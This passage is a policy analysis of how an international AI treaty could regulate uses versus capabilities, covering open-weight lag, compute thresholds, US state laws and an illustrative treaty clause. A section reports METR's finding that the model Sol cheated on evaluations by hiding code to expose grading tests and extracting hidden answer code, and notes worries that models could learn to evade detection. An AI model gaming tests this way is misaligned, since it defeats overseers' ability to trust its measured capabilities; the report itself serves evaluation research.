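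How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the lag is about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, puts it at four to seven months for cyber tasks. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. That forecast also covers closed models, so it isn't quite an estimate of the same lag.

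Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so a lag of four months would end in early August and one of seven months in early November. These lags are averages over past models. According to Mint, Chinese laboratories might need longer to match Mythos because they have fewer chips and American companies are trying to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. Mint still expects such obstacles to delay them by a year at most.

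The difference between four and seven months matters to defenders. Security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If a tiered model finds a flaw on its first day, four months allows one such period and about a month for customers to install the fix, while seven months allows two full periods. Anthropic thinks checking, reporting and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them, so the extra three months could determine whether many systems are safe when the first unrestricted model of equal ability appears.

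Even seven months is a short time for treaty members to act. The Chemical Weapons Convention's members needed more than a year and a half after the Salisbury attack to add Novichok to its schedules. A treaty that required hosts to verify users and refuse attackers would work while the most capable models were available only through hosts. A few months later, an attacker could download a similar model from a country outside the treaty, or from a member country if the treaty did not cover publication.

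Diplomats could close the second gap by banning the publication of weights for models above some level of capability, as Toh and Jain propose for their top tier. But that ban would apply regardless of a model's intended use, so the treaty on uses would contain a capability rule at its most important point. The ban would also need China's agreement, and China's leading laboratories publish most of their best models.

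The ban would have drawbacks. Toh and Jain, who support it for the most capable models, accept that open weights let people keep their data on their own machines, adapt models to neglected languages and check a developer's claims independently. Mint notes that many American firms and researchers rely on cheap Chinese models. It also argues that holding back several generations of models would give great power to the few with access and cause chaos when the models came out.

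A use-based treaty could accept the lag and use hosted control to give defenders time to prepare. This is reasonable for software flaws, which maintainers can patch, but much weaker for biology, because four months of warning would not be enough to develop a vaccine for a pathogen that nobody has seen yet.

### When the user is a state

A company that hosts a model has some influence over a government customer because it can refuse the customer's terms, but the government may be able to switch to another provider. Anthropic wanted extra restrictions on military uses of its models, and contract talks with the Pentagon broke down. According to Wingrove and Metz, the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk in March and began moving to other providers.

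A state that trains its own model, or downloads one, has no outside host at all. Other countries would have to rely on inspectors.

Recent work on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on large training runs, which inspectors can find more easily than uses. Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. A run of that size over 100 days needs about 130,000 chips if each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The chips need a great deal of electricity, and governments can track their sales. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an essay in favour of slowing AI development, adds that inspectors could work inside laboratories and data centres, examine the hardware and question the staff. The longer version in AI Frontiers' newsletter says inspectors could also direct a company's own AI agents, or outside ones they trust, to search its records for violations.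 It concludes that an unapproved training run would be extremely difficult to hide.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Suppose a server with eight chips can run 50 agents at once. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would then need 14 servers, or 112 chips, less than a thousandth of the number in the training example. A data centre could easily hide that many among its ordinary work.

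Timing widens the gap. If inspectors visited a site on one random day each month, they would be there at least twice during a 100-day training run, because the run would span at least two complete months. An attack lasting a weekend would have about a 7% chance of coinciding with a visit, and the inspectors would also have to recognise it among everything else the machines were doing.

Inspectors could check whether a state was running the approved model by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights on a server with the one the state had declared. They could send test requests to see whether the safeguards were on, read access lists to see which ministries had accounts, and re-run a random sample of logged requests to check that the log was genuine. But only the requests themselves would reveal what the model was being used for, and no army will let foreigners read what its planners ask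 an AI system.

An AI system could read the logs instead and report only whether it found a banned use. Both countries would have to trust that system, and neither would trust one the other had built. The state under inspection would also control which logs the system received. A government's network defenders and its hackers might work in the same building and send similar requests. The system would then face the same problem as with the two scans, but without a host that can check who owns the target.

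Sealed records would require less of governments. Each would keep encrypted logs and give the others a fingerprint of every log, so that any later change would be noticed. After a serious attack, investigators could ask for the logs from the relevant days. These would help settle disputes about accidents, when a government wants to show that it did nothing deliberate. But a government that planned an attack would presumably run the model on a machine that kept no log.

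## Whether capabilities can be measured well enough to be listed

Rules on use can't control a model that people have downloaded or one that a government runs for itself. A treaty that covered those cases would have to list models by what they can do, and its members would have to agree on which models belong on the list. A laboratory can test whether a sample is sarin, but AI capabilities are harder to measure. Governments have mostly used training compute as a stand-in for capability, and evaluators had serious trouble measuring capability directly in 2026.

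### What training compute misses

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against compute triggers by pointing to events around the veto of SB 1047. No research had found that models become dangerous at the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, which its supporters saw as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Many people had expected a much larger model.

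o1 was much better than other leading models at mathematics and coding. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that still beat many leading models at both. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A few months later the next small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in the same subjects. Coding skill is closely tied to hacking skill, so the bill would probably have missed models that mattered for one of the risks it was meant to address.

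The count of training operations leaves out computation at run time, and a reasoning model does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has claimed that this extra thinking time is worth as much as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. The claim comes from the company that sells the models, but other developers quickly adopted the same method.

Training has also changed. Developers used to use about 99% of their training computation for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later training took 10% to 20%, and they expected that share to rise. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 15% more for reinforcement learning. The total is 9.2 × 10^25, so the model stays below California's threshold even if the extra training made it far more capable.

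The total can also be hard to calculate. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a law would have to answer:

- Does the computation used to generate synthetic training data count?
- If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? Does a failed experiment count if it added nothing to the model?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does running it count as training?
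- If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, does a new model built on that design come under the rule even though its own training falls below the threshold? What about the models that the new one then helps to design?

Legislators can answer all of these questions, but they may answer differently. The EU counts the computation used to generate synthetic data. Illinois's new law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations for those stages and 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data exceeds 10^26 only if the synthetic data counts. Two treaty members could disagree about this model in good faith, and its developer would prefer the lower count.

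### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for compute thresholds is that they let a government ask for a risk assessment before a training run begins. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that a trigger based on capabilities would be more direct. But by the time a model's abilities are discovered, it may already have caused harm or been stolen.

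*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers how early a threshold's value becomes known, how easily people can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does fairly well on all three, since established methods exist for counting it and data centre companies may be able to confirm the figure. Outside checks matter because a rule can fail when companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, which the report says happened with an earlier AI law in New York. But compute predicts risk poorly, so the report advises against using it alone. It may work best as a simple first filter that picks out developers for closer examination.

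This is a much more modest job than deciding which models are dangerous, and o1-mini is weaker evidence against it. OpenAI made both o1-mini and much larger models, so a filter could have picked out the company even if it missed o1-mini. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation defends compute thresholds as a way to choose frontier laboratories for oversight. In May 2024 Ball himself wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that a federal reporting rule set at 10^26 operations was "basically fine".

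The filter depends on progress continuing to come largely from more computing power. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms changed that. Developers have kept training larger models since he wrote, which supports his assumption, but reasoning models and o1-mini show that size is no longer the only thing that matters.

### One model, three time horizons

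A treaty could test what models can do instead of relying on the stand-in. METR (2026) tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol in June, using a set of software tasks. METR reports a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

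| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a treaty listed every model with a horizon above 24 hours. The government of the country where Sol was built could count Sol's cheating as failure and keep it off the list. A rival government could count the cheating as success and demand that Sol be listed. Agreeing in advance to use the standard method would not settle the dispute, because the 24-hour threshold is well inside that method's interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

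Cheating also has a different meaning if the treaty is concerned with hacking. Extracting hidden source code from a computer system is close to the skill the list is meant to detect, so scoring it as failure could understate the danger. Scoring it as success would overstate the danger, because it credits the model with long projects it never did.

METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This is reasonable expert judgement, but a foreign government would have to trust an American evaluator that relied partly on an American company's data.

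METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says they were checking for confidential information and that their review changed none of its conclusions, but it also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Treaty inspectors would need the right to report their findings without the developer's permission. They would also need deep access to the company's internal systems. Sol reasoned about the test environment during the evaluation, and METR worries that a later model could appear well behaved because it has learned to avoid detection. Few governments would readily give foreigners the access needed to rule that out.

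### The software around the model

A test score also depends on the harness, the program that gives a model its tasks and passes its answers back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model on two harnesses. The test is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out, and people can solve all of them.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to compress long histories instead of losing them. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on both at six levels of reasoning effort.

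| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a treaty set its threshold at 80%, the same model, Astra, would be listed based on any of its runs on the Adapter but none of its runs on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scores even lower with low reasoning effort than with none.

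It is easy to mistakenly compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's score of 99.9% spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, called Standard. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. That comparison makes Astra's score nearly thirteen times Sol's, but on the same harness it was about eight times Sol's.

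OpenAI had found the cause of Sol's low scores in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

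OpenAI wanted a higher score because it sells the model. Under a treaty, a developer might want a lower one, and it could defend using the plain harness by citing ARC Prize's argument that a common interface gives the fairest comparison between companies. But a list of dangerous models should depend on what somebody could get a model to do with good software, since a competent attacker will write some.

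Testers can't be sure that they have found the best software to run a model with. One successful run can prove that the model has an ability, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers used the wrong settings. It is therefore easier for a government to show that a rival's model belongs on the list than to show that its own doesn't, provided that it can get access to the rival's model.

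### When a developer "cannot rule out" a capability

OpenAI's Critical level for cyber abilities is the closest thing in use to a treaty's top schedule. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches this level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find, and build working attacks on, previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is to devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets, given only a general goal. To use this definition in a treaty, diplomats would have to agree on how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes one "hardened".

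On 7 August 2026, while its tests were still preliminary, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It confirmed the classification on 1 September. A treaty that required proof would have left Astra off the list for those 25 days, although the model already existed inside the company. A treaty that listed every model whose holder couldn't rule out the ability would have covered Astra at once. OpenAI applied something like this stricter standard to itself when it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. Between rival states, however, the stricter standard would invite frequent accusations, because hardly anyone can prove that a strong model lacks an ability.

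OpenAI gathered evidence about Astra that is more useful to a treaty than a test score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, so the test can't measure how much further its ability goes. OpenAI also worried that the test's flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. In that test, Astra used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

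Foreign experts could check a working cyberattack without a scoring rule by running it on their own machine and seeing whether it succeeds. But giving it to them would also give them a weapon, at least until the software's maker fixed the flaw. Inspectors could avoid this risk by setting up the target themselves, using flaws discovered after the model finished training, and watching the model attack it. Such a test would work much less well for biology, because a full demonstration would mean making the pathogen.

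Measuring capabilities also depends on developers being willing to test for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if proof of a dangerous ability triggers the rules, developers gain by not investigating. OpenAI investigated Astra and published the result even though doing so delayed a product. A state that wanted to keep a military advantage would have less reason to be so open. Someone must therefore have a duty to test before a dangerous ability has been proved, and some other fact about the model or its developer has to trigger that duty.

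### Fixed thresholds and falling costs

Even if capabilities could be measured perfectly, a treaty that listed them would cover more people every year as AI became cheaper. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in September 2026 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the past four years, with a plausible range of threefold to thirtyfold. At the tenfold rate, work that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in three years. At the threefold rate, it would cost about $3.7 million.

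To keep the same level of control over the same abilities, regulators would soon have to monitor many more companies and countries, and eventually ordinary computers as well as specialised chips. Hanson thinks this would in effect require a world government. This problem doesn't arise under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because making sarin does not get ten times cheaper each year.

His figure describes the cost of using AI. The cost of training a model with a given ability is probably falling too, though perhaps at a different rate. A fixed compute threshold, such as the EU's, already covers more models each year. Better algorithms would also force regulators to lower it, because developers could reach a dangerous ability with fewer operations.

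A treaty could instead cover only the strongest models at any time and drop older ones. Hanson allows that this might make sense if stronger systems can restrain weaker ones that escape control. It would also suit some cyber abilities, because defenders can fix the flaws that last year's models find. But an ability to help make a pathogen doesn't become safer because newer models exist. Hanson adds that if the treaty held the strongest models back, other developers would catch up, so the number of developers it controls would still grow.

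### A trigger based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these measurements by regulating the companies that build the strongest models. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A failure inside a bank, however, can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law regulates many financial firms as whole companies. AI developers change their products constantly, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the approach used for banks suits them better.

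Their sample statute first defines the research it covers as any activity intended to develop or train advanced AI models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim that a model can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason at a level "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". The $1 billion threshold described earlier applies only to spending on this research. Legislators could choose a different amount, or count only spending on computing power.

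A trigger based on the developer applies before anyone knows what a model can do, so a law could use it to require testing. Regulators also wouldn't have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. A law based on models might require a risk report for each new model, and lawyers could argue about whether a fine-tuned version counts. A law based on developers could instead require a company to report at fixed intervals on any important new abilities it had found in any of its models, and to report major decisions in between.

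Some risks also involve more than one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose strongest model acts very capably on its own but has no secret knowledge about biological weapons, while a much weaker model has that knowledge. Neither model is especially dangerous alone, but the two could be dangerous together. The same law could deal with a spy on the staff or the theft of a secret training method, which no test of a finished model would reveal.

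The duties could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face. Intermediate duties could include using outside safety auditors and having a chief risk officer who reports to the board.

This trigger still requires some judgement about capability, because an official has to decide whether spending aims at human-level reasoning to know if it counts as covered research. That is easy for the largest developers, but harder for a car maker that spends $1 billion on driving software.

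### Three state laws

Three American states have adopted part of this approach. California's SB 53 combines its threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue threshold of $500 million for most of its duties. According to Latham & Watkins, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model above the computing threshold, and its affiliates' revenue counts towards the revenue threshold. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same two figures. New York's RAISE Act also singles out the largest developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard.

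Of these laws, only Illinois's, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028.

California's legislators narrowed their bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department makes yearly recommendations, which legislators can ignore.

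These laws keep the weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to remove, because they apply only to developers that train a model with enough operations. A company that built only models like o1-mini would not be covered, whatever its size. The laws also use revenue as a test, while the sample statute uses research spending. The example developer from earlier, with its $3 billion research budget, would be a frontier developer in California, but a large one only if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue. A laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue could do the same research without most of the duties.

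### Late entrants, split firms and state laboratories

A spending trigger works best while only rich companies can build dangerous models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against general measures of company size because small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and possibly risky models. These measures can also cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only spending on AI research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do, helps exclude those firms but can still miss small developers. If costs keep falling as Hanson describes, a later developer could match last year's strongest model for far less than $1 billion. It could also start from the published weights of a model only a few months behind the best closed ones.

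*California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for a world in which many people hold such models. They think strict rules on possession would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries, so they put more hope in strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. They still want their regulatory trigger to cover the leading developers, whose newest models may pose risks that older ones don't.

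A company could also split itself up so that no part spent more than $1 billion. Courts and regulators have dealt with this trick in banking, bankruptcy and labour law by looking at who controls the separate companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does the same. It counts as an affiliate anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, even through intermediaries. Few companies work at the frontier, so an attempt to do this would be fairly easy to spot.

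Cooperation between independent companies is harder to deal with. Four firms that each spend $300 million and share their results are running a $1.2 billion programme together, but none controls another. A law could count joint projects as one developer, but officials would then have to distinguish a joint project from ordinary publishing, since researchers at rival companies read and use each other's papers.

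A treaty would also have to cover governments' own programmes. A ministry's laboratory has no revenue, so the revenue test in the state laws would never apply to it. Its research budget may be secret, or spread between an army, several universities and a state-owned company. The same budget buys more research in some countries than in others, because salaries and electricity prices vary. Negotiators could treat each government and everything it controls as a single developer, but China and the United States might well disagree about which Chinese companies the state controls.

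Outsiders would have to check the declarations against things they can see, mainly chips and electricity. Belfield projected in 2024 that the largest possible training run in 2030 would need a data centre drawing about five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. He also notes that only one to three companies in the world carry out many of the steps in making advanced chips. A government could hide spending much more easily than a site that large. So the treaty would again rely on measuring compute, this time to find the developer. A smaller state laboratory that reached the same ability a year or two later, with fewer chips and a secret budget, could escape both measures.

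## Designs that combine uses and capabilities

A list of regulated uses can't stop a criminal with a stolen hacking model, and a compute threshold doesn't protect a job applicant rejected by a small, badly made program. Lawmakers who worry about both problems have begun to use more than one trigger for regulation. The EU, for example, added rules for systemic-risk models to its list of high-risk uses. South Korea, China and several treaty proposals also combine triggers, in different ways.

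### South Korea's two triggers

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its first trigger is use in one of ten listed sectors, including energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, hiring and lending decisions, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree. A system in one of these sectors counts as "high-impact" if it could also seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company that offers one must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technology allows, and have people oversee it.

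The second trigger is training compute. A decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and limits the trigger to systems that also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a broad and serious risk to life, safety or basic rights. Companies whose systems meet all three conditions must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, monitor safety incidents and report to the science ministry.

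The condition about state-of-the-art technology partly solves the problem that a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Once much better models are common, Grok-3, which is above the Korean threshold, might no longer be covered, but the same could happen to a model able to help make a pathogen.

Companies decide for themselves whether a system is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to confirm. The ministry can investigate and order corrections, but the largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. The EU's maximum fine for model developers is at least €15 million. When the Act took effect, the ministry's explanations focused on systems that make decisions without a person, with highly automated vehicles as the standard example. A recruitment tool whose rankings a manager reviews might therefore fall outside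 the Korean rules. It would stay on the EU's list, because human review does not affect classification there.

The Korean duties apply to companies that offer AI products or services to others. They normally don't cover a retailer that merely uses a ranking tool it has bought, and they probably don't cover a developer that keeps its best model to itself. The Act also excludes AI used solely for defence or national security. Combining use and capability triggers therefore doesn't guarantee wide coverage if both apply only to companies that offer AI to others.

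### China's single grade

In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee and computer emergency centre published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which combines where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used into one risk grade. There are five grades, from low to extremely severe. The same model could get a low grade as a homework helper in one school and a much higher one if it controlled a power grid or served 100 million people.

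In the EU and South Korea, a system is regulated if it meets either of two separate tests. Under the Chinese framework, assessors make an overall judgement. This suits general-purpose models better, because most of the danger comes from using a strong model in a sensitive setting. But the framework has no compute threshold and no formula for weighing the factors, so two honest assessors could grade the same system differently.

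Toh and Jain avoid the weighing by letting the highest rating decide. They also offer a five-level scale of autonomy, which is more definite than "level of intelligence". At level 0 a system only answers prompts, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, create further agents or change its own set-up. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the most restricted tier even if its test scores would not. An assessor can often judge a system's autonomy from its permissions, such as whether it can spend money without asking, which is much easier than measuring how well it could hack.

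The framework is non-binding guidance. China's binding measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Services able to shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they do not cover a developer's internal research.

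It is also unclear who would assess the strongest models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and military bodies with a stake in AI and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. It finds similar confusion in Washington, where a process for testing models' cyber abilities, begun under a June 2026 executive order, is voluntary and incomplete.

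### Treaty proposals with more than one trigger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty requiring audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and of its developer's information security and management. An international network of government bodies like the UK AI Security Institute would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The compute threshold is a proxy for capability, but the duties cover the whole company. The network would need a Chinese member with real authority, and the Asia Society thinks Beijing lacks such a body.

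*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, proposing a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous AI research, while letting people keep the applications they already have. Members would verify compliance with the limits by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them.

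A similar draft treaty, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict research into better or cheaper ways of making frontier models, methods for training on ordinary consumer hardware, AI outside machine learning, and advances in making AI chips (Article VIII). Under Article IV, an international agency would monitor declared training runs, selected by how much compute they use, and could demand saved copies of the unfinished model. It could order a pause if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour.

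The research list applies whatever the researcher intends, so the general-purpose problem arises in research too. A university group looking for cheaper training methods to build a translation tool for a neglected language would be doing restricted research. The drafters accept this because they think superintelligence could kill everyone, and someone who doubts that will find the list far too broad. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls its numbers guesses and suggests that a final treaty might leave them to separate agreements, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does with the details of inspections.

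Both drafts depend on the great powers wanting restraint. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, which they followed with *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each country. If they are right about the incentives, a treaty on uses alone would target the wrong stage, since the two countries would be restraining what they build. Even then, restraint would last only while each side believed the other was complying, so the treaty would still need checks.

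Other proposals would not need Washington and Beijing to agree first. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil pool their markets with the EU's and admit only models that have passed testing and independent audits. Because the rule would apply when a model is sold, it would give these countries leverage over companies that want their customers, but not over a model that its developer never sells.

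### Proposals from the laboratories, autumn 2026

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits for their models and stay below them until researchers reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, he would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

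Developers can measure perplexity with little compute while a model is still training, and without carrying out any attacks. But scores are comparable only if models are tested on the same text and haven't seen it before. Perplexity also captures little of the gains from later training, such as o1's. Pachocki's proposal would therefore have to rely heavily on his "other measurements", and he didn't say what the first limit should be.

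Amodei's outline for American legislation, published on 30 November, includes a rule that depends on both a model's capability and its use. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The rule would not cover a weak model used for AI research or a powerful model used for customer service. Amodei also wants risk assessments before training or internal use, evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies, and government power to block unsafe models. Some safety experts replied that these measures would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligence instead.

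A rule on research use requires a way to monitor the research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and have outside auditors verify the figures. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI research short of switching off the chips needs such a system, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored machines. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes lighter reporting, in which the companies its framework covers would report to the federal government on their automated AI research every quarter and on important changes within four business days.

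The categories would be easy to abuse. A project that trains one model to supervise another might count as safety research or as AI research, and a company near its limit would choose the label that kept it under the limit. Auditors would again have to judge purposes, but they would have access to the staff and the code, which no inspector has when a criminal runs a downloaded model.

### An illustrative clause

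The text below is an illustration that no government has proposed. It borrows from the designs above and from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which pairs a purpose test with schedules of chemicals.

> **Illustrative article**
>
> 1. *Purposes.* Each Party shall ensure that nobody acting for it or on its territory trains, adapts or uses an AI system to make biological or chemical weapons, to damage hospitals or power and water supplies through cyberattacks, or to launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. An AI system used for a lawful purpose may have only the tools and network access that the purpose requires.
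>
> 2. *Controlled activities.* Nobody may do the following with a model listed under paragraph 3 without a licence from the Party concerned: (a) test its ability to attack computers or design pathogens; (b) use it to develop other AI models; (c) give other people its listed abilities or publish its weights.
>
> 3. *Closer checks.* A developer shall notify the Inspectorate before it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or any general-purpose model if it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The Inspectorate shall test the model during training and before anyone uses it. If the Inspectorate finds an ability named in the Annex, or cannot rule one out, it shall list the model. It may then examine the developer's security, records and test environments, and suspend a controlled activity until the developer corrects a fault.
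>
> 4. *Defence.* Paragraphs 2 and 3 do not apply to models that only armed forces hold.
>
> 5. *Review.* The Parties shall review the figures and the Annex every year.

Compute and spending determine only which models the Inspectorate tests. A harmless model selected this way is tested but not banned. A licence is required only for a controlled activity that involves a listed model, so a student who uses an ordinary chatbot to fix a training script does not need one. Paragraph 5 would also have to let the Parties replace a measure that has stopped working, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends for thresholds in general.

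The exemption in paragraph 4 is there because the United States and China would probably not sign without it. The chemical convention has no such exemption, and its inspectors visit military sites.

The table compares this clause with four simpler designs: an EU-style list of uses, a purpose test with no lists, a schedule that imposes duties on everyone who holds a sufficiently capable model, and a rule for developers above a spending threshold.

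| Case | Use list | Purpose test | Capability schedule | Developer trigger | Mixed clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that ranks job applicants | Covers it | Misses it, since hiring is lawful | Misses a small, specialised tool | Misses it unless a large developer makes it | Misses it |
| A hospital using a general chatbot | Depends on the task and the provider's documents | Leaves the hospital alone | Burdens the hospital if the model is on the schedule | Reaches only the developer | Reaches only the developer |
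| A firm scanning its own network | Leaves the firm alone | Leaves the firm alone | Burdens the firm if the model is on the schedule | Reaches only the developer | Requires vetting if the firm needs a listed ability |
| A criminal group with an open-weight model | Misses it | Bans the attack, but usually acts afterwards | Can stop publication, but can't recall copies | Can bind the publisher, but not the group | Bans the attack and later publication, but can't recall copies |
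| A developer's agents doing its own research | Misses it unless the list names AI research | Misses it, since research is lawful | Covers it if the rule starts before release | Covers it | Covers it for listed models |
| A state's military use | Excludes it | Bans a few uses, with no way to check | Covers it if states accept inspection | Covers state laboratories only if the treaty counts them | Bans a few uses, with no routine checks |

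### Where the mixed clause still fails

By design, the clause does not protect the job applicant. Protection against biased rankings depends on each country's discrimination and employment laws, and the signatories disagree about those laws. A national list of uses protects applicants better, so a country would need its own law alongside the treaty.

The design fails more seriously against the criminal group. Paragraph 2 can stop a developer from publishing a listed model, but it does nothing about weights that are already public or that come from a country outside the treaty. The group may not need a listed model, since simple methods were enough in Anthropic's incidents. Paragraph 1 makes the attack illegal and requires every Party to prosecute it, but this helps only if someone finds the attackers.

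The clause covers research inside the largest developers, but a smaller laboratory can stay below both figures in paragraph 3 and never have to notify anyone. A large developer could keep a model just short of the abilities in the Annex and use it for research without a licence. The Annex could list the ability to do AI research. Inspectors would then need a way to measure that ability without relying on the developer's own models, which Anthropic's measurement relies on.

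The military exemption in paragraph 4 is the largest loophole. A government that breaks paragraph 1 has little reason to expect discovery, and it can use the exemption to shield anything it doesn't want inspected. For example, it could move a listed model's successor into an army laboratory before training starts. A contractor that also sold the model to civilians would lose the exemption, but a state laboratory would not.

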